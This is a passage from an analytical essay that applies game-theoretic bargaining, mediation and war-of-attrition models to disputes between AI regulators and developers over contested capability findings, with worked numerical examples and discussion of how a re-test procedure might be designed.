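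The data on real lawsuits are mixed. Klerman and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Joel Waldfogel that found the evidence more consistent with Priest and Klein than with the one-sided models. But Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and court awards in closing statements from New York cases had very similar distributions and nearly equal averages. One interpretation they offer is that selection effects are small or absent.

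In Friedman and Wittman's equilibrium, settlements and contest results both average 0.5 even though the disputes behind them are very different, so equal averages alone would not show that the disputes are similar. The similar distributions in the New York cases are harder to reconcile with the model. At $c = 0.1$, the model's settlements all fall between 0.3 and 0.7, while its contest results can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If disputes over AI systems behaved like the New York cases, the model would be wrong about the terms of settlement as well as about which disputes settle.

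### More than one equilibrium

Friedman and Wittman's linear solution is not the only equilibrium. Suppose every regulator demands 1 and every developer offers 0. At $c = 0.1$, no regulator or developer can gain by changing only its own proposal, since to get a deal a regulator would have to settle for nothing and a developer would have to accept the full restriction. Every dispute then ends in a contest. Though Friedman and Wittman call this equilibrium trivial and set it aside, it describes a broken-down relationship in which each side expects an impossible demand from the other and so has no reason to make a reasonable one.

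In another equilibrium, the parties settle only at a round number, such as 0.5. Regulators with signals up to $4c$ propose 0.5 and the rest demand 1, while developers with signals of at least $1 - 4c$ propose 0.5 and the rest offer 0. At $c = 0.1$, the regulator with a signal of 0.4 is indifferent between settling and a contest. The developers that would agree to 0.5 have an average signal of 0.8, so a contest against them would impose 0.6 on average and leave the regulator with 0.5 after its cost of 0.1. The developer with a signal of 0.6 is indifferent for the same reason. The parties settle $16c^2$ of disputes, or 16%, which is close to the 18% in the linear equilibrium. They are not the same disputes, however. For example, a regulator with a signal of 0.4 and a developer with a signal of 0.6 settle in this equilibrium but go to a contest in the linear one.

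Friedman and Wittman claim that, apart from trivial equilibria, their solution is essentially the only symmetric equilibrium made of straight-line pieces. To prove this, they have to rule out the case in which everyone always names 0.5, but the argument in their working paper does so only when $c$ is below 0.25. When $c$ is 0.25 or higher, even a regulator with a signal of 1 does no better in a contest than by settling at 0.5, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to settle at 0.5. When $c$ is between 0.25 and 1/3, therefore, the same game can end with no contests or with up to an eighth of disputes contested.

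The problem gets worse when both sides have imperfect evidence about the same fact. Klerman and colleagues found that when both sides name terms at once, their model has infinitely many equilibria, but they found none in which both sides' terms change smoothly with their evidence. In one group of these equilibria, the plaintiff makes the same demand whatever its evidence, and the defendant either pays or goes to court. They call this plaintiff obstinate, but it is choosing its best reply and would behave differently if it expected the defendant to do so, whereas an obstinate type holds to its demand whatever it expects. Plaintiffs who go to court in these equilibria win only as often as plaintiffs with weak cases would, because the defendants who fight are the ones with strong cases. If instead the defendant makes the same offer whatever its evidence, the plaintiffs who go to court win as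 often as those with strong cases do. A modeller who observes only how often regulators win contests therefore can't tell whether the regulators' evidence is poor or the two sides are in one of these equilibria.

Friedman and Wittman expected correlated signals to make little difference. They argued that one can split each signal into a part common to both sides and a part private to each, and that only the private part affects bargaining. This works if both sides can see the common part. In a dispute over a capability finding they usually can't, since each has only its own test results and must guess how much these reflect the system rather than the test. Klerman and colleagues' results show that this guess affects bargaining.

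The assumption that all signals are equally likely affects the numbers more than the general pattern. Friedman and Wittman show that with other distributions, higher costs still make both sides more moderate, except in an unusual case of which they found no example. Cheap contests also still attract the extreme disputes, and expensive ones the middling disputes. But the 18% and the gap of 0.4 will change if most systems that come to a regulator's attention produce signals near 0.8, and a modeller would then have to solve the game again with a realistic distribution.

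Friedman and Wittman suggest testing their predictions in the laboratory, where an experimenter can assign the signals and set the cost. In the worked model, pairs playing the linear equilibrium should settle 18% of the time when $c = 0.1$ and 87.5% of the time when $c = 0.25$. Disputes with middling outcomes should be the least likely to reach a contest at the lower cost and the most likely at the higher one. If pairs habitually name one half, they should settle 16% of the time at the lower cost and always at the higher one.

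## When any procedure can guarantee settlement, and what a mediator adds

At a cost of 0.1 per side, parties who both have private evidence and name terms simultaneously settle only 18% of their disputes. A government that wanted fewer contests might try longer talks, sealed reports or a go-between, but there are too many possible procedures to examine one at a time. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it, is a way to examine them all together.

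### One test for every procedure

According to the revelation principle, a coordinator can reproduce the result of any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each side in confidence for its private evidence and applying a rule that both sides knew beforehand, with both sides reporting honestly. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why. The coordinator takes the two reports, works out what parties with that evidence would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a side could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as though its evidence were different, so the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium.

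For example, a developer with a signal of 0.8 and a regulator with a signal of 0.3 settle at 0.533 when both name terms at the same time. A coordinator who receives those two signals can calculate the offer and the demand, then announce 0.533 directly.

To prove that no procedure can achieve some result, we therefore only need to show that no rule with honest reports can. Such a rule must ensure that neither side can gain by misreporting and that each side, knowing its own evidence, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by refusing. In a dispute over a capability finding, refusing means going straight to the contest.

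### A theorem about trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite applied this test to a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so sometimes the buyer values the object more and sometimes the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no procedure can make the two trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more.

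If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 to make efficient trade possible, which equals the average gain from trade. Without that money, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The two can achieve this by each naming a price and splitting the difference. Friedman and Wittman's litigation game has the same form, except that failure to agree leads to a contest instead of no sale.

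The theorem does not carry over to disputes over findings because they differ from a sale in the two ways noted earlier. Fighting always wastes something, and its value to each side depends on the other side's evidence. One fixed term can settle every dispute if each side's only secret is its own cost of fighting. For example, when everyone knows that the contest would impose a restriction of 0.5, both sides will accept 0.5 whatever their costs.

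*Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that even for trade the result depends on a standard assumption about how people value money, and that two traders who dislike risk enough can trade efficiently.

### The most that any procedure can settle

Myerson and Satterthwaite's method still works for disputes over evidence, but the calculation must be redone. Suppose, as in the one-round models, that a contest imposes the average of the regulator's signal $v$ and the developer's signal $u$ and costs each side $c$. A regulator can copy the report of one with a slightly higher signal. If the dispute settles, it gets the same terms as that regulator but gains more from settling, because it would have done worse in a contest. For it to report truthfully, the rule must let it gain at least as much by doing so. Similarly, developers can copy those with slightly lower signals.

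Let $s$ be 1 in disputes that settle and 0 in the others, and let $E$ stand for the average over all disputes. Adding up the gains that keep everyone honest, and requiring that the saved contest costs cover them, gives

$$2c\,E[s] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 E[s\,v] + \tfrac12 E[s\,(1-u)]$$

This simplifies to requiring that, across the settled disputes, the developer's signal exceed the regulator's by at least $1-4c$ on average. At $c = 0.1$ the gap must average at least 0.6, but it would average zero if every dispute settled. The largest possible share settles when the settled disputes are all those with a gap of at least 0.4, whose average gap is exactly 0.6. The same disputes already settle in Friedman and Wittman's linear equilibrium, so no procedure can settle more than 18% of disputes in this setting, with or without a mediator.

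The linear equilibrium remains the best possible up to $c = 1/6$. Above that, other procedures can do better, and once $c$ reaches 0.25, a fixed term of 0.5 settles every dispute.

### Strong and weak sides

A model with only two types per side shows more clearly what a mediator can do. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, wrote it for international conflicts. Two sides divide a stake of 1. In a dispute over a finding, the regulator's share would be the restriction $x$ and the developer's would be $1-x$. Each side is strong with probability $q$, independently of the other, and only it knows whether it is. A contest shrinks the stake to $\theta$. Equally matched sides get half of what is left on average, and a strong side gets a share $p$ against a weak one. (In the basic game $p$ stood for the restriction that the contest would impose.)

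Suppose some rule settles every dispute. Hörner and colleagues show that it is enough to consider rules that treat the two sides alike. Equal reports then bring an even split, and a side that reports strength against a weak opponent gets some share $b$. A weak side that falsely claimed strength would get $b$ instead of 1/2 against a weak opponent, and 1/2 instead of $1-b$ against a strong one. Either way it would gain $b - 1/2$, so $b$ cannot exceed 1/2 if weak sides are to report honestly. A strong side therefore gets at most 1/2, and it will take part only if the contest offers no more than that:

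$$\theta\left[\frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,p\right] \le \frac12$$

When this condition holds, everyone accepts an even split, so no elaborate rule is necessary. With $\theta = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the condition requires $q$ to be at least 0.6875. Strong sides must be common because a strong side wants to fight only if it is likely to meet a weak one. At $q = 0.3$, a strong side expects 0.624 from the contest, so it refuses the even split.

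Settlement is harder to guarantee when both sides test the same system. If half of all systems are dangerous and each side's test is right 80% of the time, a regulator with an alarming result expects the developer to have a clean one with probability 0.32. If an alarming result makes the regulator strong and a clean one makes the developer strong, each strong side then expects 0.618 from the contest. The argument about $b$ doesn't depend on what each side believes about the other, so settlement still cannot be certain. In this example, the chance that a strong side meets another strong side never exceeds one half, however poor the tests are, so it cannot reach the 0.6875 needed to guarantee settlement. The contest would have to destroy about 35% of the stake for both sides always to accept an even split.

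### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

When no procedure can guarantee settlement, the aim is to settle as often as possible. Hörner and colleagues compare three arrangements. An arbitrator hears each side in private and can enforce an award once both have agreed to take part. A mediator also hears them in private but can only recommend terms, which either side may reject. In direct talks, the two sides send their claims to each other. The table gives the settlement rates from their formulas for $\theta = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$. The second column shows the highest rate an outsider could achieve by proposing one set of terms without hearing from either side.

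| Chance that a side is strong | One proposal, no talks | Direct talks | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hörner and colleagues proved that the last two columns are always equal, which is surprising because the arbitrator seems to have an advantage. At $q = 0.6$, the best award gives a strong side 0.673 against a weak one. If the strong side learned that its opponent was weak, it would rather fight for 0.72, but the award binds it.

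The mediator avoids this problem by keeping the strong side uncertain about its opponent's strength. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator recommends 0.72 for the strong side about 79% of the time and an even split otherwise, which gives the strong side 0.673 on average. When both are strong, it recommends an even split in 31% of cases. A strong side that is recommended an even split therefore believes its opponent is weak with probability 0.31. Fighting would give it 0.72 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. That averages 0.5, the same as the even split, so it has no reason to refuse.

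In the other 69% of disputes between strong sides, the mediator gives up and the contest follows, even though both would have accepted an even split. Every weak side would claim to be strong if doing so never led to a contest, so Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator can commit to walking away. Without that commitment, they argue, a mediator may do no better than direct talks, and the parties wouldn't agree to arbitration at all.

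With these numbers, a mediator beats direct talks only when $q$ lies between about 0.52 and 0.69. At $q = 0.3$, the best mediator reveals each side's type anyway. A mediator helps more generally when contests destroy much of the stake. If a contest destroys 30% of it, the settlement rate at $q = 0.3$ is 91% with a mediator and 88% with direct talks. In that case, a strong side might pose as weak to find out whether its opponent is weak too, and then attack. A mediator can discourage this by sometimes giving two weak sides unequal shares, so that neither learns its opponent's type.

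Whether mediation helps also depends on what the private information is about. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in mediation, and explain that the parties in Fey and Ramsay's model had private information about their costs of war, not about their chances of winning. Hörner and colleagues also compare mediation only with simple direct talks, in which each side speaks once or twice. Longer exchanges could in theory do better, though the extensions they tried didn't match mediation.

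### When effort decides the contest

So far a contest has had a fixed cost. Real ones become expensive because each side hires lawyers and runs more tests to outdo the other. The usual way to model this is the Tullock success function, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which makes a side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If the sides spend $e_1$ and $e_2$ on a stake $S$, the first side chooses its effort to maximise

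$$S\,\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_2} - e_1$$

Each side adds effort until one more unit brings exactly one more unit of expected winnings, which for side 1 means $S\,e_2/(e_1+e_2)^2 = 1$. With equal stakes, both sides spend $S/4$. Together they use up half the stake, and each has an expected payoff of $S/4$.

Both sides spend less when the contest is uneven. If the same amount of evidence costs one side three times as much as the other, each spends about 0.19 of the stake, because the weaker side partly gives up and the stronger side can compete with less effort.

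Beliefs therefore affect spending, and a refused offer changes beliefs. Suppose each unit of evidence costs the developer either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and costs the regulator 1. The regulator will spend about 0.21 of the stake. If the developer refuses a decent offer and the regulator concludes that the developer's cost must be low, the regulator raises its spending to 0.25. This reduces a low-cost developer's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.25. If the regulator's own cost is 3, the same refusal leads it to cut its spending from 0.22 to 0.19. Refusing an offer can thus make a low-cost opponent spend more and a high-cost opponent spend less, so parties may accept or refuse terms partly to influence what the other side believes.

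Hörner and colleagues leave this out, because their contest destroys the same share of the stake whatever the parties learn in the talks. *Managing a conflict* (Balzer and Schneider, 2021) lists Bester and Wärneryd (2006) and Zheng (2019) among the papers that make similar assumptions. In its own model, each side has a high or low cost of producing evidence, and the side with the better evidence wins outright, which is a limiting case of the Tullock function. A third party hears both sides in private and then either settles the case or sends it to a hearing.

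Take one of their examples, in which a side has a cost of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise a cost of 3. A low-cost side expects 0.53 of the stake from a hearing, so it refuses an even split. The best procedure nevertheless settles 10 disputes out of 11. It has three features that Hörner and colleagues' mediator lacks:

- It leaves the two sides unequal if the talks fail. One of them then thinks its opponent has low costs with probability 0.6, and the other with probability 0.4. The imbalance keeps spending down, and the side with worse prospects in the hearing gets better settlement terms in return.
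- What a side learns from failed talks doesn't depend on what it reported. Otherwise it could lie in order to learn more, or to mislead its opponent.
- Nobody can be sure of a settlement. Two high-cost sides still fail about 3% of the time, and two low-cost sides 55% of the time. If high-cost pairs always settled, a failure would prove that somebody had low costs, and a high-cost side could pretend to be that somebody and frighten its opponent.

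Balzer and Schneider also found that the parties spend less in a hearing after failed talks than they would have spent without any talks. A mediator who cannot impose terms achieves all this as well as an arbitrator does, so the two remain equally effective when effort matters.

### Choices for a re-test

Nobody has proved these results for AI systems, but they do suggest how a government might set up a re-test for disputed findings.

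Someone has to run it, and the models point to two separate bodies: a mediator who hears both sides in private, and a tester who decides the matter if mediation fails. The mediator in these models has no evidence of its own and favours neither side, which rules out an agency mediating a dispute over its own finding. It must also be able to stop. Balzer and Schneider note that commercial mediators advertise their settlement rates, and a mediator with that incentive might keep looking for a deal in cases where it had promised to quit. A fixed date on which the case passes automatically to the tester would help.

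The rules on disclosure matter most. The mediator should take reports separately, and neither side should be able to work out the other's report from the terms it receives. If the parties can influence the re-test through effort, as when each submits its own experiments, the mediator should also control what they learn from a failure. Hörner and colleagues point out that the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure requires full transparency between the parties, which would remove the mediator's advantage in their model.

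A mediator also needs several possible outcomes to work with. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) covers the simpler case where one side has all the information and the other only decides. If the deciding side has just two options, such as allowing or blocking a release, a mediator adds nothing to the two parties' welfare beyond what long direct talks can achieve. With three options, both sides sometimes gain from a mediator. Staged access would give a regulator more than two options.

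A cheaper re-test makes fighting more attractive. In Hörner and colleagues' model with $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$, halving the loss from fighting from 20% of the stake to 10% reduces the share of disputes that settle from 67% to 56%. The average loss per dispute still falls, from 6.6% of the stake to 4.4%, because each contest wastes half as much. A government that cares about waste, or about learning the truth, may therefore prefer a cheap re-test even though more disputes reach it. It could also let the tester design and run all the experiments, so that the parties have little to gain from outspending each other.

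Public money could raise the settlement rate instead, but it can cost more than it saves. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, McAfee showed in 1991 that an uninformed third party willing to run a deficit can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. In the averaging contest with $c = 0.1$, a regulator with the strongest evidence won't take less than 0.65 on average, and a developer with the strongest evidence won't concede more than 0.35. If every dispute settled, a side's average terms could not depend on what it reported, so all regulators and developers would have to get those terms. The third party would pay the difference of 0.3 per dispute to save contest costs of 0.2.

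A good procedure might also encourage disputes. Meirowitz, Morelli, Ramsay and Squintani (2019) argue that the danger of war deters countries from entering disputes, so institutions that reduce the danger can encourage them to arm. A developer that expected a smooth re-test might likewise spend more preparing to contest findings, or release models it would otherwise have held back.

### Penalties announced in advance

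A regulator that can commit before any dispute begins may not need to bargain. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study a firm that has a private estimate of its product's risk and can pay for further tests before launching or abandoning it. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product causes damage, and the penalty is capped below the full harm. After damage occurs, the regulator sees how strong the firm's evidence of safety was at launch.

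Setting the maximum penalty in every case produces too little testing. Suppose a launch would bring the firm 1 and the penalty cannot exceed 5. Without further tests, the firm would break even at a 20% chance of damage. If society would gain 2 from a safe launch and lose 40 from damage, it would break even at 5%. Poggi and Strulovici proved that whenever the ratio of harm to benefit for society exceeds the ratio of the maximum penalty to the firm's profit, the firm launches on weaker evidence than it should.

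Since the regulator can't raise the penalty for careless firms, it has to lower it for careful ones. Its penalty schedule keeps the maximum for launches on weak evidence, then lowers the penalty at a chosen level of evidence by just enough to make testing to that level worthwhile. Further drops can suit firms with different initial estimates of their product's risk. Under this schedule, firms that privately think their product is riskier gather stronger evidence before they launch.

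The regulator also doesn't need the confidential reports of private beliefs that a mediator depends on. Poggi and Strulovici showed that a single schedule based on evidence can achieve whatever the regulator could achieve by asking firms to declare their private estimates at the start and offering each a different contract.

This works only if harm eventually appears and someone can trace it to the product. Capability findings mostly lead to restrictions before any harm has occurred, so the theory is less reassuring for them. In an example from Poggi and Strulovici, the regulator charges firms according to their evidence whether or not damage follows, and the firm with the riskier product launches on weaker evidence than the firm with the safer one. A schedule of restrictions tied to test results could have the same flaw, so its designer would have to check for it.

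The regulator must also keep its word after something has gone wrong. A developer that had tested thoroughly would be entitled to a reduced penalty just when the public was angriest. If the developer expected the regulator to impose the maximum anyway, it would have less reason to run the extra tests.

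## Disputes in which one side may never give way

In the games so far, each side accepts any terms that leave it better off than a contest would. Some parties refuse even those terms. A statute may forbid a regulator from clearing a model that falls short of a fixed standard, so its officials have no concession to offer. A chief executive who has promised customers that the full product will return may find it too humiliating to agree to a partial restriction. Engineers who are certain that a finding is a laboratory artefact may think it dishonest to accept any restriction based on it.

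An obstinate type holds to its demand and never gives way. A flexible type weighs gains and losses, and it may imitate an obstinate one. Suppose a regulator can't tell whether a developer is obstinate. If it is, the regulator would do better to accept its terms today than to wait. A flexible developer can exploit this by refusing every compromise. Its reputation, meaning the probability that the other side assigns to its being obstinate, rises each day it holds out, because some flexible developers would have given way by then. When both sides behave like this, the dispute becomes a war of attrition, in which delay harms both sides until one gives way.

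The private information in these models is about how a player will behave, and it need not have anything to do with how dangerous the system is.

### Why a new offer amounts to giving way

Thomas Schelling described bargaining in 1960 as a struggle to commit oneself to a favourable position. Roger Myerson turned part of this idea into a theorem in his 1991 textbook on game theory. In Myerson's model, as Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, two players take turns making offers. One has a small chance of being an obstinate type that insists on a certain share, and everyone knows the other is flexible. If both are patient, the possibly obstinate player gets almost all of that share, even if delay hurts it more than it hurts its opponent.

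Suppose the regulator may be obstinate, insisting on 0.8 of the stake, and the developer is certainly flexible. The developer holds out only if it expects a flexible regulator to relent soon. Each time the regulator doesn't relent, the developer becomes surer that it never will, so the developer must accept by some last date. Shortly before that date, the developer can hope for little, because even a flexible regulator can get its 0.8 by waiting slightly longer. The developer would then hold out only if the regulator were quite likely to relent in the short time left. The same reasoning applies to the second half of that time, then to the last quarter, and so on. These chances of relenting would add up to more than the whole probability that the regulator is flexible, which is impossible. The developer therefore accepts almost immediately when offers are frequent.

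Suppose both sides may be obstinate, and the regulator lowers its demand from 0.8 to 0.7. An obstinate regulator would never do that, so the developer learns that the regulator is flexible. The regulator is then the known flexible player in Myerson's game, and it gets little more than the developer's current offer. Since a new offer has nearly the same result as giving way, each side's only real decision is when to give way.

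Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, proved that when either side may be an obstinate type and both can make offers frequently, the outcome approaches that of a simpler game in which each side announces a demand and then chooses only how long to wait. The result holds for almost any schedule of offers.

### The war of attrition step by step

Suppose the regulator and the developer again divide a stake of 1, with the restriction $x$ as the regulator's share. The regulator demands 0.8 and the developer demands 0.6, so the developer offers a restriction of 0.4. No court or tester can end the dispute, and neither side gets anything until one gives way. Each day of delay reduces the value of a settlement by 2% for the regulator and 6% for the developer. Each side is obstinate with probability 0.1.

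The game fits a developer whose product is off the market during the dispute better than it fits the regulator. A regulator that only wants the model restricted already has what it wants while the dispute lasts. The game does fit a regulator that wants something only an agreement can provide, such as repaired safeguards or access for its testers.

Let $a_R$ and $a_D$ be the demands, $k_R$ and $k_D$ the daily costs of delay, and $z_R$ and $z_D$ the prior reputations. Abreu and Gul showed that this game has only one equilibrium. It has three properties:

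- At most one side gives way at the very start with positive probability. If the regulator expected the developer to do so, it would wait a moment to see whether that happened before giving way itself.
- After that, each side gives way at a constant rate that makes its opponent indifferent between waiting and giving way. There can be no later date on which one side is especially likely to give way. The other side would hold out for that date, so the first would have no reason to wait for it.
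- Both reputations reach 1 at the same moment. A flexible side that became certain of facing an obstinate opponent would give way immediately. The opponent would then hold out for that moment, and its rate of giving way would not be constant.

The constant rates follow from the cost and benefit of one more day. By giving way, the developer would get 0.2, so waiting a day costs it 6% of 0.2, or 0.012. If the regulator gives way instead, the developer gets 0.6, which is 0.4 more. The developer is indifferent if the regulator gives way at a daily rate of 0.012/0.4, or 3%. In general,

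$$\lambda_R = \frac{k_D\,(1-a_R)}{a_R+a_D-1} = 0.03 \qquad\qquad \lambda_D = \frac{k_R\,(1-a_D)}{a_R+a_D-1} = 0.02$$

The rate at which each side gives way depends on how much delay hurts its opponent. The regulator has to give way faster because nothing else would persuade an impatient developer to wait.

By Bayes' rule, a side's reputation is its prior reputation divided by the probability that it has not yet given way. If the regulator doesn't give way at the start, its reputation after $t$ days is $z_R e^{\lambda_R t}$, and it reaches 1 at

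$$T_R = \frac{-\ln z_R}{\lambda_R} = \frac{2.303}{0.03} = 76.8 \text{ days}$$

The developer's would take 2.303/0.02, or 115.1 days. Because the regulator is more likely to give way on any given day, each day on which it doesn't is stronger evidence that it is obstinate, so its reputation grows faster. The two must reach 1 together, so the developer needs a head start. It gets one by giving way at the start often enough that, if it doesn't, its reputation jumps:

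$$F_D(0) = 1 - z_D\,e^{\lambda_D T_R} = 1 - 0.1 \times 4.64 = 0.536$$

The overall probability that the developer gives way immediately is 0.536. Obstinate developers never give way, so a flexible one does so immediately with probability 0.536/0.9, or about 0.6. If the developer holds out at the start, its reputation for obstinacy rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

| Day | Disputes still open | Regulator's reputation | Developer's reputation |
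|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after any immediate concession | 46% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 77 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 1% of disputes still open at the end are those in which both sides are obstinate, and these never settle. In disputes that last beyond the start, the regulator gives way about three times in five. It gets its full demand in 72% of all disputes, but an observer who ignored the quick settlements would conclude that it was the weaker side.

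A flexible developer is willing to give way at the start, so its expected payoff is what it gets by doing so, 0.2. A flexible regulator expects 0.8 if the developer gives way at the start and otherwise no more than the 0.4 it could take immediately:

$$0.536 \times 0.8 + 0.464 \times 0.4 = 0.614$$

These payoffs add up to 0.814. Nearly all of the remaining 0.186 is lost to delay, and the rest is lost in the few disputes that never settle.

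### Patience, demands and reputation

The side whose reputation would take longer to reach 1 gives way at the start. The table changes one number from the example at a time. The payoffs are for flexible sides.

| Change | Gives way at the start | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer, 54% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Developer's daily cost is 4% | Neither | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
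| Developer's daily cost is 2% | Regulator, 68% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Regulator demands 0.7 | Developer, 72% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Regulator demands 0.9 | Regulator, 44% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Developer is obstinate with probability 0.2 | Developer, 7% | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Patience helps. If delay barely harmed the regulator, flexible developers would nearly always give way at the start. An American-style letter that takes effect immediately could have this result if the regulator were in no hurry to reach a final agreement. If the developer loses 4% a day from delay, the sides are evenly matched and neither gives way at the start. Delay then wastes 0.4, the amount by which the two demands together exceed the stake.

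Larger demands weaken a bargainer. If the regulator demands 0.9 instead of 0.8, the developer gains only 0.1 by giving way, so it loses less by waiting. The regulator can then give way more slowly without making the developer impatient, but its reputation also grows more slowly, and it becomes the side that has to give way at the start. Demanding 0.7 gives the regulator slightly more than demanding 0.8 and raises the developer's payoff by half. A regulator that opens with an extreme demand to leave room for compromise makes a mistake in this game, because it can't compromise later without giving up everything.

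The last row shows why the model is hard to use for prediction. Doubling the probability that the developer is obstinate reduces its chance of giving way at the start from 54% to 7%, and nobody can estimate the probability of obstinacy to within a factor of two. That probability may also depend on events outside the dispute. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), for example, one party faces two opponents, and if it gives way to either, the other learns that it is flexible.

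A mediator can sometimes reduce the waste. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2019 model by Fanning in which a mediator publicly proposes a deal only if both sides have privately accepted it. Like the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model, this one must sometimes let a deal fail even though both sides would accept it. In symmetric disputes, the best mediation improves on direct bargaining if the sides dislike risk, or if the share an obstinate side demands exceeds the probability that a side is obstinate. For example, mediation could help if obstinate sides demand more than half and each side has a one in ten chance of being obstinate.

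### When obstinacy is very rare

The prior probabilities of obstinacy matter much less when they are small. If both equal $z$, and the regulator still demands 0.8 and the developer 0.6, the developer gives way at the start with probability $1 - z^{1/3}$. This probability is 54% when $z$ is one in ten, 78% when $z$ is one in a hundred, and 90% when $z$ is one in a thousand. As $z$ approaches zero, the probability approaches one, so the regulator's payoff approaches its full demand of 0.8.

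Reputations grow exponentially, so the side whose reputation grows faster eventually overcomes any fixed advantage its opponent had at the start. If the regulator is obstinate with probability one in a million and the developer is ten times as likely to be obstinate, the developer still gives way at the start 90% of the time. This result holds in the limit only if the two probabilities shrink at the same rate, so that neither becomes infinitely larger than the other.

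In this limit, a side that expects its opponent to hold a demand of 0.8 or 0.6 would often prefer to make a different demand of its own. Abreu and Gul therefore also let each side choose which of many obstinate types to imitate. The regulator's reputation grows faster if $\lambda_R > \lambda_D$, that is, if

$$k_D\,(1-a_R) > k_R\,(1-a_D)$$

Suppose the regulator demands 0.75. The left side is then 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.015. The right side is smaller than that whenever the developer demands more than 0.25, and any smaller demand would be compatible with the regulator's. By demanding 0.75, the regulator can therefore get almost 0.75 whatever the developer does. The same calculation shows that the developer can get almost 0.25 by demanding 0.25. Together these guarantees use up the whole stake, so neither side can do better and nothing is left for delay to consume:

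$$x = \frac{k_D}{k_D + k_R} = \frac{0.06}{0.08} = 0.75$$

The developer in the base example does worse than this in the limit because it asks for too much. If it asked for 0.25 instead of 0.6 against a regulator that demands 0.8, its reputation would grow faster than the regulator's, and it would end up with 0.25 instead of 0.2.

A side's choice of demand also changes its reputation. Suppose one developer in ten is obstinate and half of the obstinate ones demand 0.6. If every flexible developer also demands 0.6, a developer making that demand has a reputation of only 0.05. If a third of the flexible ones do, the reputation is 0.14. An obstinate demand becomes less convincing as more flexible developers imitate it, so they have less reason to all choose the same one. Abreu and Gul used this effect to show that even with many possible demands there is only one equilibrium outcome.

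### If everyone knows that both sides are flexible

If everyone knows that both sides are flexible, the war of attrition has many equilibria. The daily rates of 3% and 2% remain the same, but nothing determines who gives way at the start. Either the developer or the regulator may do so, with any probability up to 1, so the regulator's payoff can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. If there is some chance, however small, that each side is obstinate, only one of these equilibria remains, because the two reputations must then reach 1 at the same time.

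Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12* of an MIT course on game theory, points out that without obstinate types, the side that values the prize less can, strangely, win more often. This happens in equilibria where neither side ever gives way at the start, because the less eager side has to give way more slowly to keep its opponent indifferent between waiting and giving way. When obstinate types exist but are very rare, the side that values the prize more almost always wins.

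Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model makes a single prediction without obstinate types. Two patient players with no secrets take turns making offers, and if they respond equally fast, they agree immediately on the split just derived, 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction depends on how quickly each side replies, however. If the regulator needs three days to prepare each counter-offer and the developer needs one, Abreu and Gul's summary of the theory implies that the regulator's share falls from 0.75 to about 0.5. A government agency would lose a quarter of the stake just because its approval process is slow. In Abreu and Gul's own model, such differences have no effect when both sides can reply quickly enough.

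The parties can also hurt or help each other while they bargain, for instance by tightening interim restrictions or withholding test access. Abreu and Pearce (2007) studied such bargaining in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. When both sides are flexible, a folk theorem applies, so almost any division of the stake can be an equilibrium. Allowing for many possible obstinate types on each side again yields a single prediction as those types become rare.

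### Which obstinate types people expect

The single prediction depends on what kinds of obstinacy the parties think possible. Abreu and Gul assume obstinate types who demand a fixed share and accept nothing less. They credit a referee with an example of an obstinate player who demands a certain share but would secretly accept 80% of it. A flexible opponent may then offer the 80%, and the order and timing of offers can matter again.

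Some parties may only pretend to be firm. Fanning and Wolitzky discuss a type of player that announces an unconditional demand, holds it for a long time, and then accepts anything. Suppose regulators have learned that most developers who swear never to compromise give in after two months. A regulator facing such a promise will wait out the two months, and a developer that means what it says suffers because others bluff. The usual prediction holds only if obstinate players are open about how they will behave later.

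The outcome also depends on whether a side becomes obstinate before or after it makes its demand. In a model by Shinsuke Kambe, each side is flexible when it chooses its demand and then, with some known probability, becomes unable to retreat from it. The sides choose exactly compatible demands that would make the war of attrition a tie, so they agree immediately. If delay costs are 2% for the regulator and 6% for the developer, and each side has a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck, the regulator gets a share of 0.75. If the developer's chance is two in ten, the regulator gets 0.68.

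A legal mandate usually exists before anyone makes a demand, so Abreu and Gul's model suits it better. A public pledge is closer to Kambe's model, because the demand comes first and the embarrassment of abandoning it comes later. With the same chances of obstinacy, the base example loses 19% of the stake to delay, while Kambe's version loses nothing. A modeller who specifies only that each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate has therefore left out whether the obstinacy arises before or after the demand.

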